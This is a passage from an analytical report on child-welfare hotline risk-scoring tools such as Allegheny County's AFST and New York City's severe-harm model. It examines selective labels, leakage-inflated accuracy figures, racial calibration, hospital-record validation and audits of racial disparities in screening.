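A model trained only on the investigated children, without data on how alarming each call was, would associate a long history with a lower chance of placement. It would also estimate the average risk for children with no history at 17.5 percent, when it is really 10 percent. Version 2 uses the type of allegation, which should reduce this error, but it lacks most of what a screener hears on the phone. If investigators and judges are quicker to remove a child whose family has a long file, however, that will push the model toward giving history too much weight. The net effect could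 go either way, so selective labels don't necessarily make history look worse than it is.

The agency learns the outcome for some screened-out children later, when someone calls again and it investigates. Chouldechova and colleagues found in preliminary analyses that their models still performed well for children who were reported again soon after being screened out. This is mildly reassuring, but the models' accuracy is still unknown for children whom nobody reported again, and a short file is most likely to be misleading for those children.

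Researchers studying bail have dealt with a similar problem by comparing judges who release different shares of defendants. That works when courts assign cases to judges largely at random. Chouldechova and colleagues doubt that it would work at a hotline, where screeners and supervisors sit together and influence one another's decisions. Two papers that use the Allegheny County referrals, *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) and *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), explore filling in missing outcomes where experts consistently make the same decision. If nearly every screener would dismiss a certain kind of call, the method treats such calls as low risk. But screeners can share a mistake. If they all dismiss the fifth call from an angry ex-husband, the model will learn to rate such calls as low risk, even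 when the report is true.

Re-referral has the opposite difficulty, because the agency can observe it for every child but the screening decision affects whether it happens. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a paper about how language models choose prediction targets, estimates from real screening data that about 30 percent of the children would be re-referred within six months if the agency screened them all out, and 20 percent if it screened them all in. A family that screeners nearly always investigate would therefore look safer in the data than an equally troubled family that they nearly always dismiss. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019) argues for estimating and testing the risk under a stated decision, such as screening out, instead of mixing outcomes from both decisions. The developers of version 1 had done part of this by training the re-referral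 model only on screened-out children.

### How the early accuracy figures came out too high

The first published accuracy figures for the AFST were wrong, and two of the mistakes are easy to repeat. Chouldechova and colleagues explain that the original team picked the test records at random, one child and one referral at a time, so siblings ended up in both the training and test data. The same child could also appear in both, through different referrals. Siblings usually have the same placement outcome, so the training data already contained many of the test answers. The team also used all the records, including the test records, to choose the 71 variables in the placement model.

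After correcting both mistakes, Chouldechova and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.74 for a close copy of the tool. The original report gave 0.76 for the model without race. In its 2018 answers, the county gave 0.70 and referred readers to the paper by Chouldechova and colleagues. That paper lists 0.70 for a regression that used all the variables, so the county may have quoted the wrong row.

The error was small for a simple regression but much larger for a flexible method. In early 2017 the developers reported an AUC of 0.88 for a random forest, which combines hundreds of decision trees. With properly separated records, Chouldechova and colleagues got 0.77. The forest had most likely learned to recognize particular families. History variables make this easier, because siblings share much of their record and few other families have the same combination of dates and counts. A buyer whose vendor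 advertises an AUC near 0.9 should ask whether any family appears in both the training and test records.

### Whether the score means the same for Black and white children

A score is calibrated by race if children with the same score have the same chance of the outcome, whatever their race. The copy of version 1 was not calibrated at the top of the scale. Among investigated children who scored 20, 50 percent of the Black children and 30 percent of the white children entered placement. A white child with a 20 had about the same chance of placement as a Black child with an 18.

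The tool may have exaggerated the danger to white children, or investigators and courts may have removed Black children more readily when the danger was the same. Placement records can't settle the question, because the placement decisions themselves are in doubt. Chouldechova and colleagues considered recalibrating the scores within each racial group, which would raise Black children's scores relative to white children's. If the gap came from unequal removal, recalibration would build that inequality into the screening decision.

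Version 2's figures for the two groups are closer together. Its AUC was 0.744 for Black children and 0.774 for non-Black children, and the confidence intervals overlap slightly. Children with the high-risk flag were 3.1 times as likely to enter placement as those without it among Black children, and 3.2 times as likely among non-Black children. The county still noticed that non-Black children were getting slightly higher scores than their placement rates justified. All of these comparisons use the agency's own decisions as the correct answer.

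### New York City's choice of a rarer outcome

New York City's child-protection agency chose to predict severe harm. It began using its model in May 2018, according to the city's public list of algorithms. A later edition of the list, *Algorithmic Tools CY 2023* (2024), explains that the model scores investigations on their tenth day and gives each one the score of its highest-risk child. The agency investigates about 50,000 cases a year and has enough senior staff to review about 3,000 of them, so it reviews those with the highest scores. Because the investigation is already under way, the score can't start one, but it can lead to more home visits, more calls to teachers and relatives, or a referral to services.

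The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* draws on an internal audit that the news outlet obtained through a records request. It reports that the model uses 279 variables and learned from cases in 2013 and 2014 that ended in severe harm to a child. Washington (2025), in *Biomedical Surveillance in the Child Welfare System*, describes this model and a related one as using more than 260 data points and training cases from 2009 to 2017. The two accounts may describe different versions, or the longer period may include the years from which the agency took family history. Anyone auditing the model should ask for the dates of the training cases, because only cases from 2018 onward can reflect the model's own influence.

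Although the score predicts a different outcome, its inputs still include a family's past involvement with the agency, any injuries that caseworkers found earlier, and the number and length of calls about the child. Washington, who interviewed 13 Black parents, describes how caseworkers collect health and family details during investigations, often from parents who feel unable to refuse. A family that has been investigated before can therefore have a fuller record than an equally troubled family that the agency has never visited. Predicting injuries instead of agency decisions should still help, because the model should give less weight to inputs that reflect only how much attention a family has received.

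How much predicting severe harm helps depends on how it is defined. A hospital's record of a broken leg comes from outside the agency, but the agency's own investigators decide whether an allegation of serious abuse is founded. The internal audit concluded that the training data probably contained "some implicit and systemic biases" because the agency investigates some families at disproportionate rates. The Markup adds that injuries to Black children can attract more suspicion than similar injuries to white children.

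The audit also found that the model's predictions about hundreds of cases "are more likely to be incorrect than correct". This is largely because severe harm is rare. The agency flags 3,000 cases a year, so for most flags to be right, more than 1,500 investigations a year would have to involve a child who later suffers severe harm. If the true number were 250, a perfect model would catch all 250 and still be wrong about 2,750 of the 3,000 families. A realistic model might catch 100, so 97 percent of its flags would be wrong, but reviewing 3,000 cases at random would catch only about 15.

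The AFST is similar, though it predicts a much more common event. In version 2's test data, 43 or 48 percent of the referrals flagged as high risk led to a placement (the report gives both figures), so slightly more than half did not.

Whether so many false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens to the families and on what the agency would do instead. In the internal audit, the model identified past cases of harm more accurately than the agency's older criteria, such as a child under one or a caretaker who had abused drugs. According to Vice, agency officials told state auditors that the model was less biased than caseworkers' discretion. But the agency told The Markup that it had not studied how the extra review affects a case, including whether the child ends up in foster care. Without such a study, nobody can say whether catching the 100 justifies the extra review of the other 2,900.

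### Checking the score against hospital records

Allegheny County instead kept placement as the outcome, then checked whether high scores were also associated with injuries in hospital records. The developers linked the county's referrals to visits at UPMC Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh, which most of the county's children use. In the check of version 1, children with a score of 20 were 17 times as likely as those with a score of 1 to have a hospital visit for a physical assault (3.14 percent against 0.18 percent). For accidental falls, the ratio was only 1.4. The contrast is encouraging because assaults have more to do with how adults treat a child than ordinary falls do.

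That check had two flaws that favored the tool. It included injuries from before the referral, some of which may have prompted the call. It also gave each child the highest score from any of their referrals, so a child with six referrals had six chances to score 20. For version 2, the developers repeated the analysis in four ways, including one that picked a referral at random and counted only later injuries. They found a positive relationship between scores and injuries each time.

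The strongest published figures come from *Hospital Injury Encounters of Children Identified by a Predictive Risk Model* (Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, *JAMA Pediatrics*, 2020). Three of the tool's developers and a physician from the hospital were among its authors. The study followed 47,305 children and compared the 5 percent who scored highest to the half who scored lowest.

| Hospital encounter | Highest 5%, per 1,000 | Lowest half, per 1,000 |
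|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 14.5 | 4.9 |
| Abuse injury | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Suicide or self-harm | 1.0 | 0.1 |

These differences are large, and the scores had no association with cancer, which served as a placebo test. Together, these results are good evidence against the claim that the tool predicts only the agency's behavior. But the study compares the two ends of the scale, and screeners rarely need help telling a 20 from a 5. Recorded abuse injuries were also rare in the highest group, at about 2 per 1,000. More than half of investigated children with a score of 20 enter placement, but many removals do not involve an injury that a hospital would see.

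The study's racial labels also need checking, because the two groups may be reversed in the abstract. It describes 59.6 percent of the children as Black, but 44 percent of the version 2 records, which come from an overlapping period, concern Black children.

The version 2 report makes a comparison closer to the actual decision, between all referrals that would have met the high-risk rule and all the others. The odds of a later hospital visit were 89 percent higher after a high-risk referral (odds ratio 1.89).

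| Later hospital encounter | All children | Black children | Non-Black children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Abusive injury | 1.46 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide or self-harm | 1.71 | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer (placebo) | 1.23 | 0.90 | 1.68 |

For all three kinds of injury, a high score is more weakly associated with injury among Black children than among non-Black children. In version 1, however, a score of 20 was associated with more placements among Black children. These figures come from different versions of the tool, but together they raise the possibility that some Black children had high scores because of how closely the agency watched and how readily it acted. The odds ratio for Black children could also be lower because those below the cutoff had more injuries than other children below it, even if the score was equally good at identifying endangered children in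 both groups.

### The cancer result

The cancer row makes this harder to interpret. Bad parenting doesn't cause childhood cancer, so if the score measures danger at home, the odds ratio should be close to 1. For non-Black children it is 1.68, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.16 to 2.43, which excludes 1. That odds ratio is slightly higher than the one for abusive injury, so the county's report is too confident in concluding that there is no strong correlation between cancer and the scores and that the tool accurately identifies children at risk of "abuse-related injuries only".

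Something other than danger probably raised the hospital figures for high-scoring non-Black children. They may have been more likely to use this hospital, or easier to match between the two sets of records. A seriously ill child also sees nurses and doctors often, and they must report a parent when the child misses treatment. Version 2 counts earlier allegations of medical neglect, so cancer would be an imperfect placebo because the illness itself could lengthen the child's record.

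Any of these explanations might inflate the injury odds ratios too. A crude correction is to divide each one by the cancer odds ratio for the same group. The odds ratio for abusive injury then falls to 0.95 for non-Black children and rises to 1.37 for Black children, which reverses the racial pattern. Cancer is rare and its odds ratios are imprecise, so the corrected numbers are unreliable. Still, the reversal shows that the version 2 table isn't enough to determine whether the score works better for one group. The table also treats 82,211 referral records as separate children, though there were only about 46,500 children. Unless the analysts adjusted for this, the intervals are too narrow.

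Hospital injuries are a limited measure of maltreatment. *Risk of Maltreatment-Related Injury* (Lee, Gonzalez-Izquierdo and Gilbert, 2012) examined 260,294 hospital admissions in England of children under five with a fracture or a head or neck injury. Hospitals had recorded a link to maltreatment in 3.2 percent of them. Doctors surely miss some cases, but most injuries in an "any injury" measure are probably ordinary accidents. Many maltreated children also never appear in such data, since a neglected child, even one left alone for days, may never break a bone. *Prevalence of Injuries Among Medicaid Enrolled Infants* found that 70 percent of the maltreated children it studied had no recorded injury before the diagnosis.

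### Deaths and near-deaths

Pennsylvania reviews every death or near-death from suspected maltreatment, and the developers compared these cases with the scores. Version 1 flagged 49 percent of the children in these cases for automatic screen-in, compared with 24 percent of all referrals. The same cases can't independently test the cutoff, because the county chose it to capture as many of these children as possible. They are also a weak test of prediction, because most of the events happened before the referral or at about the same time. Only 18 scored referrals came more than 50 days before the event, and half of those had a score of 15 or higher.

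Though few, these cases show how hard the decision was without the tool. Of the 21 children who died or nearly died more than 50 days after a call, screeners had screened out 10, or 48 percent, compared with 52 percent of General Protective Services referrals overall. On this limited evidence, they were barely better at spotting these children than if they had chosen at random.

For version 2, the developers counted only events more than 50 days after the referral. Each additional point on the scale was associated with 0.074 more deaths or near-deaths per 1,000 children (confidence interval 0.040 to 0.108), so a ten-point difference corresponds to less than one additional case per 1,000. This relationship is statistically clear and is some of the best evidence that the score contains information about serious danger, but it is far too weak to predict which child will die.

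### What a successful check shows about the history variables

All these checks test the complete score, which can pass even if its history variables contribute nothing. Suppose that a tool flags a child only if the family has both a long history and other risk factors, and that the four groups below are equally large.

| Other risk factors | History | Injuries per 1,000 | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
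| Many | Long | 20 | Yes |
| Many | Short | 20 | No |
| Few | Long | 5 | No |
| Few | Short | 5 | No |

Children with the same other risk factors have the same injury rate whether their file is long or short, so history has no relationship with injury here. The tool still appears to work, because the flagged children have 20 injuries per 1,000 and the others average 10. History only determines which of the endangered children are investigated, and the tool misses the half with short files.

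A weak result for the complete score also wouldn't prove that history is useless, since poor variables elsewhere in the score could obscure its predictive value. Putnam-Hornstein's finding that an earlier report predicted injury deaths is more direct evidence for history than any of the AFST checks, because it isolates the report from other risk factors at birth.

The original developers published one comparison that separates referral counts from the rest of the model, though only for placement. They tested a rule that selected every referral in which any child or adult had at least two referrals in the past year. The rule selected 21 percent of referrals, and 15 percent of the children in them entered placement within two years, compared with about 10 percent of all children. Among the 21 percent of referrals with the highest model scores, the placement rate was 27 percent. Recent referrals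 alone therefore predict placement to some extent, but much less well than the full model does.

Records from outside the agency may not be enough alone either. *Medicaid claims alone have high sensitivity but low specificity* tested a model that used only medical claims to identify abuse and neglect in children aged ten and under. Its AUC was 0.62, and it flagged about nine in ten of the children who had not been maltreated. This makes it less likely that a developer could drop all agency records without making the predictions worse, though it doesn't prove that an agency's files would have done better at finding the same children.

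An agency with linked hospital data can test its history variables by comparing later serious injuries among children who have similar ages, allegations and other records but different numbers of earlier referrals. It should run the comparison separately for screened-out, unfounded and founded referrals, and separately by race. To check the hospital data, it should repeat the comparison with cancer or another unrelated illness as the outcome. If injuries rise with the number of earlier referrals, the count is measuring danger that the other variables miss. If placements rise and injuries don't, the agency should suspect that the count mainly predicts the agency's own decisions, although neglect that leaves no injury could produce the same result.

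## How unequal reporting becomes unequal screening

Some groups of families have more past referrals on record than others, so a score that uses referral history leads to unequal rates of investigation, even if race is not one of its inputs.

### A gap from a rule that ignores race

Suppose a hotline takes calls about two groups of children. In Group A, 40 percent of the reported children have two or more earlier referrals, compared with 25 percent in Group B. In both groups, the model puts half of the children with two or more earlier referrals in its top band, along with a tenth of the other children.

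| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported children with two or more earlier referrals | 40% | 25% |
| Flagged from among them (half) | 20% | 12.5% |
| Flagged from among the rest (a tenth) | 6% | 7.5% |
| Total flagged | 26% | 20% |

If the agency investigates only the flagged referrals, the screen-in gap between the groups is 6 percentage points. Two children with the same referral history are equally likely to be flagged whichever group they belong to, so the whole gap comes from one group having longer referral histories.

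The difference between the groups is wider among all children than among reported children. If callers report 100 of every 1,000 children in Group A and 50 of every 1,000 in Group B, the rule flags 26 per 1,000 in Group A and 10 per 1,000 in Group B. An advocate can truthfully say that Group A's children are investigated at 2.6 times the rate of Group B's, even though the agency is also right that its rule accounts for a ratio of only 1.3 and that the twofold difference in callers' reporting accounts for the rest.

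In Illinois, the racial disparity is much larger when measured among all children than among reported children. According to a Newswise summary, Black children's share of investigations, founded investigations and foster-care entries in 2022 was more than twice their share of the state's children. But *Understanding Black-White Disparities in Illinois Child Welfare* (2026), which used 2021 records, found that investigators confirmed allegations for 24.8 percent of reported Black children and 22.3 percent of reported white children. The report rates were 98.5 per 1,000 Black children and 51.2 per 1,000 white children. Multiplying the report and confirmation rates gives about 24 Black children and 11 white children per 1,000 with a confirmed allegation, a ratio of 2.1. Nearly all of this disparity arises in reporting, before the agency makes any decision.

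### When a gap is unwarranted

The 6-point gap doesn't show whether the rule is unfair. If Group A's reported children were in more danger, a good rule would flag more of them. An unwarranted disparity is a difference in treatment between groups whose children face the same risk of harm. To measure it, an analyst compares endangered children in one group with endangered children in the other, does the same for safe children, and averages the two gaps:

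unwarranted disparity = (gap among endangered children × share endangered) + (gap among safe children × share safe)

The result for the invented rule depends on what a long file means. The table assumes that the two groups are the same size.

| Meaning of two or more earlier referrals | Gap among endangered | Gap among safe | Unwarranted disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All children with them are in danger, and no others are | 0 | 0 | 0 |
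| 30% of children with them are in danger, and 10% of others | 6.7 points | 5.4 points | 5.6 points |
| Nothing: danger is equally common whatever the file | 6 points | 6 points | 6 points |

The middle row is probably closest to real life. There, a long file triples the chance that a child is in danger in both groups, so the developer can correctly say that the same history means the same thing for everyone. But a safe child has a 23.7 percent chance of being flagged in Group A and an 18.2 percent chance in Group B, because most children with long files are safe and Group A has more of these children.

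So a score can be unbiased by the developer's definition and still lead to more investigations of safe children in one group than in the other. Checking that a score of 18 means the same for both groups won't reveal this gap. A more accurate predictor would shrink it, because fewer safe children would have high scores.

### The 2023 audit of the Allegheny tool

Marissa Gerchick and colleagues at the ACLU and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) looked for such a gap in the AFST. The county gave them de-identified referral records from 2010 to 2014, with about 800 variables, along with the weights for several versions of the tool and three months of live data from early 2021. They applied the weights in use in July 2021 to the records that the developers had set aside for testing, and counted the households that would have met the high-risk rule.

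The rule would have labeled 33 percent of Black households high risk, compared with 20 percent of other households. Like the county, the auditors counted a household as Black if at least one person on the referral was recorded as Black.

This 13-point gap is hypothetical. The records predate the tool, no screener acted on the scores, and a supervisor can override the high-risk default. *How Policy Hidden in an Algorithm is Threatening Families*, the ACLU's plain-language summary, therefore stresses the words "could have". The test records also appear to come only from referrals that the county had already screened in, so the gap among all callers' referrals might be larger or smaller.

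#### Scoring a household by its highest child

When the auditors compared individual children, similar shares of Black and non-Black children received each score, except for 1 and 20. The gap widened when the auditors gave each household the score of its highest-scoring child, as the county does.

In one example, a caller is worried about a five-year-old who scores 5, but the county's rule labels the whole referral high risk because a 15-year-old sibling scores 18.

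The county has a reasonable argument for this. Its staff must assess every child on a referral, a policy older than the tool, and its documents call the labeling of one child as the alleged victim "somewhat arbitrary". If an investigator will look at every child, the one at highest risk matters. But the developers mostly reported the tool's accuracy child by child, while screeners use it by household. When the auditors measured accuracy by household, they sometimes found a lower AUC and more false alarms.

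Taking the highest score also penalizes large families. If each child had an independent 15 percent chance of scoring 18 or more, a household's chance of reaching the cutoff would be 15 percent with one child, 28 percent with two and 48 percent with four. Siblings share much of their history, so the real increase is smaller. Household size doesn't explain the whole racial gap, because Black households had higher average scores than other households with the same number of children.

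#### Variables that never expire

The auditors' other objection is to what they call "ever-in" variables, which record whether a person has ever been in a particular government system. One flags a household if anyone in it has been in the county jail, regardless of the charge or whether it led to a conviction. This flag applied to 65 percent of referrals of Black households and 40 percent of other referrals. A similar flag for juvenile probation applied to 27 percent and 9 percent, respectively.

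A parent who spent a night in jail 15 years ago cannot remove the flag and may not know about it. According to an Associated Press story on the Pulitzer Center's website, families and their lawyers have no right to see the scores. That makes errors hard to find, let alone challenge.

These flags explain less of the racial gap than the objection suggests, though. Among referrals listing five or more people, the model refitted without them still recommended screen-in more often for Black households. The gap was 15.6 percentage points instead of 17.4, so removing the flags closed about a tenth of it. The case against them rests more on fairness to the individual and on the auditors' finding that accuracy barely changed without them.

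The auditors' "ever-in" group covers jail, juvenile probation and public benefits, but not the nine history variables in version 2 that have no time limit. Nobody has published a refit of the model without those nine, so the effect of very old referrals on the gap is unknown.

### What the county and the developers say

The auditors asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 and had received none when they published. The ACLU says the tool's designers didn't respond either.

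The county has challenged an earlier calculation of racial gaps in AFST screening. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (2022) reports that county employees told the researchers in April 2022 that the county's own analysis used a different dataset and prepared it differently. The county then sent new data that marked the families it was already working with. Calls about families with open cases don't lead to ordinary screening decisions, so including them can change the measured gap. An auditor should agree with the agency on which referrals are eligible before calculating anything.

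The study by Rittenhouse and colleagues, two of whom built the tool, is the closest thing to a reply from the developers, though it doesn't address the audit point by point. They mainly argue that the right comparison is with screeners who had no score, and that those screeners already treated the groups differently. They give three measures of the gap before August 2016.

| Comparison of referrals involving Black and white children | Screen-in gap before the tool |
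|---|---|
| All referrals | 10.9 points |
| Same AFST score and similar referral details | 6.4 points |
| Same potential for later placement | About 9 to 10 points |

The audit's 13-point gap in high-risk labels would therefore not mean a 13-point increase in the screen-in gap. Many of the labeled families would have been investigated anyway, and the screen-in gap narrowed after the county adopted the tool. Rittenhouse and colleagues also dismiss simulations in which the software decides alone, because the county never meant to use it that way. That is a fair objection to reading 33 and 20 percent as predicted screen-in rates, but a weaker one to the audit's narrower claim that one way of displaying the same scores produces a larger racial gap than another.

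The second row of the table could mislead a buyer. Comparing families with the same score assumes that the score measures risk correctly. If closely watched families score higher because of their recorded history, matching on the score hides part of the disparity. The third row avoids this problem by measuring whether a child left at home entered foster care within six months. But if the agency and the courts remove Black children more readily, this measure overstates the danger to those children and understates the unwarranted gap.

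Rittenhouse and colleagues add that racial differences in reporting are "outside the reach of a screening tool". They are right that a tool can't change who calls the hotline today, but its developers decide how much an earlier call adds to the score.

### Michigan's near-random assignment

The best measurement of unwarranted disparity comes from Michigan, where researchers could use the near-random assignment of cases to estimate missing outcomes. *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2023) studied 206,570 calls to the state's hotline between January 2017 and June 2019. The phone system sends each call to whichever of the 162 screeners is available and has waited longest, so screeners on the same shift should get about the same mix of families. Local offices assign most investigations in rotation, so investigators in the same office should also get similar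 mixes.

The study measures danger by whether the agency would investigate the child again within six months if the child stayed at home. Researchers can observe this for children who stay at home but not for those in foster care. If a screener's calls almost never end in placement, researchers can observe nearly all of the outcomes, and because the phone system assigned the calls by chance, the children are typical of everyone reported. Baron and colleagues plotted each screener's rate of later investigations against the screener's placement rate and extended the line to a placement rate of zero. They estimated the risk at 12.9 percent for Black children and 14.1 percent for white children.

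With those two figures, they could calculate how often screeners screened in the endangered children of each race:

share of endangered children screened in = 1 − (share of all children who are endangered and screened out) / (share of all children who are endangered)

For instance, if 14 percent of reported children were endangered and 5.6 percent were both endangered and screened out, screeners would have screened in 60 percent of the endangered children. The calculation for safe children works the same way.

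When Black and white children had the same potential for a later investigation, screeners screened in the Black children more often, by 5 percentage points. The raw gap was 5.3 points, so differences in measured risk explain almost none of it. Adjusting for age, allegation, caller and other details gave a gap of only 3.7 points. Baron and colleagues warn that such adjustments can remove part of the discrimination along with the legitimate differences, because discrimination may operate through those details.

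The estimate depends very little on extrapolation. Only 2 percent of calls led to placement, so the researchers could try every possible assumption about how many of the placed children were endangered, from none to all. The estimate stayed between about 4.95 and 5.1 points. The gap was 5.2 points among children with no potential for a later investigation and 3.8 points among those with that potential.

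#### How much of the placement gap starts at screening

Calls about Black children were also 1.1 percentage points, or 55 percent, more likely to end in foster care than calls about white children with the same potential. Baron and colleagues attribute 13 to 19 percent of this gap to screeners and the rest to investigators. The screeners' share is small because few investigations end in placement. Investigators placed 3.0 percent of the white children and 4.2 percent of the Black children they saw, so five extra investigations per 100 calls lead to roughly 0.15 to 0.21 extra placements, or 14 to 19 percent of the 1.1-point gap.

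Screening affects a family's record more than that share suggests. Per 1,000 calls, the gaps amount to about 50 extra investigations but only 11 extra placements. About a quarter of Michigan's investigations ended in a founded allegation, so 50 typical investigations would add about 12, though investigations of borderline calls would probably lead to fewer. In a model like version 2 of the AFST, these allegations could raise the family's later scores.

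The placement gap was concentrated among endangered children. In that group, 7.9 percent of Black children and 3.9 percent of white children entered foster care. Baron and colleagues suggest that the agency may be failing to protect white children in dangerous homes. They rely on earlier Michigan research that found placement improved children's later outcomes, so the same gap might deserve a different judgment in a state where foster care does more harm.

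#### What the Michigan result can't settle

A later investigation requires a new call and another decision to screen in, so if people report Black families too readily, the study overstates the danger to Black children. Baron and colleagues acknowledge this and say this overstatement would make their estimate of the unwarranted gap too low.

A more important limit here is that the researchers dropped 129,701 calls about children with another report in the past year, because those cases often go back to the first investigator instead of into the rotation. The study is still good evidence that human screeners can create an unwarranted gap without a risk score. But because it leaves out the children with the most recent history, it can't show how much of a gap comes from counting earlier referrals.

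### Whether reporting gaps match gaps in harm

A tool that used Black children's longer files would be easier to defend if those files were longer only because the children were in greater danger. Drake, Jones and colleagues tested this in *Racial/Ethnic Differences in Child Protective Services Reporting, Substantiation and Placement* (2023), using national data from 2005 to 2019. The 13 researchers, including Putnam-Hornstein, who helped build the AFST, divided the rate for Black children by the rate for white children, both for reports and for other measures of hardship and harm.

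| Measure | Black rate divided by white rate |
|---|---|
| Reports to child-protection agencies | Below 2 |
| Child poverty, single-parent families, teen births, adults without a high-school degree | 2 to about 3 |
| Deaths recorded by child-protection agencies | Slightly above 2.5 |
| Infant deaths, homicides, very early births, very low birthweight | Higher than for reports |
| Unintentional deaths | About the same as for reports |

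Drake and colleagues reasoned that if people reported Black children far more often than the danger to them justified, the ratio for reports would be well above the other ratios. It was lower than nearly all of them. They concluded that the data provide no evidence of overreporting specific to Black children, but allowed that people may overreport children of every race.

The Illinois study reached a similar conclusion by comparing neighborhoods. Black children had 44.5 more reports per 1,000 than white children. Adjusting for neighborhood poverty and single-parent families reduced the difference to 1.3, which was no longer statistically significant. In neighborhoods with at least 300 children of the group in question, Black children's adjusted rate was 7.3 per 1,000 lower than white children's.

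#### The critics' case

Some of the criticism is mostly rhetoric. The National Coalition for Child Protection Reform (NCCPR), an advocacy group that wants fewer investigations and removals, opens its *Analysis of Drake et al. "Racial/Ethnic Differences in Child Protective Services Reporting"* (2023) by calling the researchers a "caucus of denial". A later NCCPR post (2025) makes a better argument. It responds to Drake's claim that neglect must be serious because it causes most maltreatment deaths. In 2023, agencies confirmed neglect of 377,742 children and attributed 1,252 deaths to neglect, or about one death for every 300 confirmed cases. Deaths may therefore be a poor guide to the ordinary neglect allegations in most files.

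Overhage, Beyer and Iruka (2026) object to explaining differences in reporting by poverty alone. Some states' laws define neglect to include a parent's inability to afford what a child needs. A caller there who reports an empty refrigerator is following the law, and poorer groups will be reported more often even if their parents are no more careless or cruel. Adjusting for poverty then removes the effect that the critics object to.

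Researchers also disagree about whether the gap remains when families with similar incomes are compared. According to AEI, a conservative think tank that sides with Drake, Harold Briggs found in a paper that Black children were overrepresented at every stage even at the same income, and he blamed racism. Drake and others then reanalyzed the paper and found several problems with its data. The neighborhood results from Illinois fit Drake's side better on this point.

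The most direct evidence of biased reporting comes from hospitals. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite studies from 1985, 1999 and 2002 in which doctors were more likely to report possible abuse when the child was Black and more likely to overlook it when the child was white. Unlike national ratios, these studies compare children with similar injuries. But they are old and cover only one kind of reporter. They also mostly concern physical abuse, while the AFST's screening decisions mostly concern neglect.

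#### Why both sides can be right

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Suppose that reports per 1,000 children break down as follows.

| Reports per 1,000 children | White | Black | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child in danger | 10 | 25 | 2.5 |
| Child safe | 40 | 70 | 1.75 |
| All reports | 50 | 95 | 1.9 |

In these invented figures, the Black-to-white ratio is lower for reports (1.9) than for harm (2.5), as Drake and colleagues found. Reports about Black children are also more often correct, since 74 percent concern a safe child, compared with 80 percent for white children. But a safe Black child is still about 1.75 times as likely as a safe white child to be referred. This is the part of the reporting gap that would make a count of referrals unfair to safe families, and national ratios can't rule it out.

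The choice of benchmark also matters, and a survey of maltreatment is a closer benchmark than birthweight or high-school completion. The last national survey to count unreported maltreatment, from 2006, found that 49.6 of every 1,000 Black children were endangered, compared with 28.6 of every 1,000 white children. That ratio, 1.7, is slightly below the 1.9 for reports in Illinois. The dates and places differ, so the comparison doesn't prove overreporting.

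Drake and colleagues also seem to contradict the Michigan study. In their 2017 data, after adjustment, Black children who had been reported had 18 percent lower odds of a founded allegation than white children and 22 percent lower odds of placement. Part of the difference is geographic, since Michigan's investigators placed a larger share of Black children than of white children even before any adjustment. The rest may come from method. Drake and colleagues compared children who had similar allegations and callers and lived in counties where people of their race had similar incomes. Baron and colleagues compared children with the same potential for a later investigation and counted any effect of poverty on the decision as part of the disparity. They calculated limits on the placement gap for almost every state and found that, among high-risk children, it was typically at least as large as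 in Michigan.

For a screening tool, the cause of the longer files matters less than whether they still predict danger after accounting for the model's other inputs. Even if poverty explains the entire racial gap in reporting, a model that counts referrals will still give higher scores to poor families, and to Black families because a larger share of them are poor. The higher scores are justified only to the extent that poverty leads to reports by endangering children, rather than by making their parents more likely to be noticed or blamed.

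### Poverty, disability and parents who grew up in foster care

There is much less evidence about other groups. Poor families acquire longer files, as the re-referral rates among the Midwestern children showed, but Kim, Schneider and Kim (2026) note that researchers know less about how poverty affects agency decisions than about its link with maltreatment.

In Colorado, Grimon and Mills found no evidence that hotline screen-in rates differed by socioeconomic status, gender or ethnicity. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined Allegheny County referrals that qualified for mandatory screen-in and found no apparent relationship between the screen-in rate and the poverty rate of the family's neighborhood. This second result suggests that staff treated flagged families from rich and poor neighborhoods alike, but a gap caused by referral history would arise earlier, in which families are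 flagged.

Poor families can also have short files. Nationally, Hispanic children are poorer than white children, yet Drake and colleagues found that callers reported the two groups at about the same rate. In Illinois, the reporting rate was about a quarter lower for Latino children than for white children. Other measures of harm, such as infant deaths, were also similar for the two groups nationally, which suggests that many Hispanic children are safer than their families' incomes would predict. But some immigrant families may avoid the clinics and offices whose staff make reports, and for these families a short file is weak evidence that the children are safe.

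For *Calculated Risks*, Washington (2026) reviewed more than 1,200 pages of documents and interviewed 12 Black parents about New York City's model. Washington argues that zip code, use of services and case history stand in for race. Some parents said a flag had moved them up the list for public housing, so a high score can bring help as well as scrutiny. Interviews can't show how much more often the model flags poor or Black families.

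The 2023 audit provides a limited measurement related to disability. The version the auditors studied had three behavioral-health variables: whether the alleged victim had any history in the county's records, whether the alleged perpetrator did, and how many days had passed since a parent last used behavioral-health services. The auditors compared pairs of people whose records matched except for the perpetrator's flag and found that the person with the flag scored 0 to 3 points higher. A three-point increase would move a family from 15 to 18, where investigation becomes the default if a child is young enough.

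The county's behavioral-health data come from public programs, so a parent who pays for a private therapist may have no flag. A record of treatment also isn't the same as a disability, and the data miss many disabilities. The auditors didn't compare screen-in rates for disabled and other parents. The issue has still drawn official attention. NCCPR's *The machine has labeled you as high-risk* (2023) reported that the U.S. Justice Department had taken an interest in the tool.

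No comparable measurement exists for parents who grew up in foster care. Neither the audit nor the Michigan study examined them as a group. The study of 781 young mothers found more reports among those with a childhood record, but it didn't test how a risk score would rate them.

A foster care placement usually starts with a referral, so almost every parent who was in care as a child has at least one. If version 2's flag for an alleged perpetrator's earlier referrals includes those from childhood, it marks nearly all of these parents. Their children's scores could then be higher because someone once reported the grandparents. A parent who grew up in another state's foster system might have no flag, since the county may not hold the record.

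## What screening workers do with a score built on history

The feedback loop occurs only if scores change what staff decide. In studies of three western counties and two in Pennsylvania, how staff used the scores depended a good deal on how the agency presented them.

### A randomized trial in Colorado

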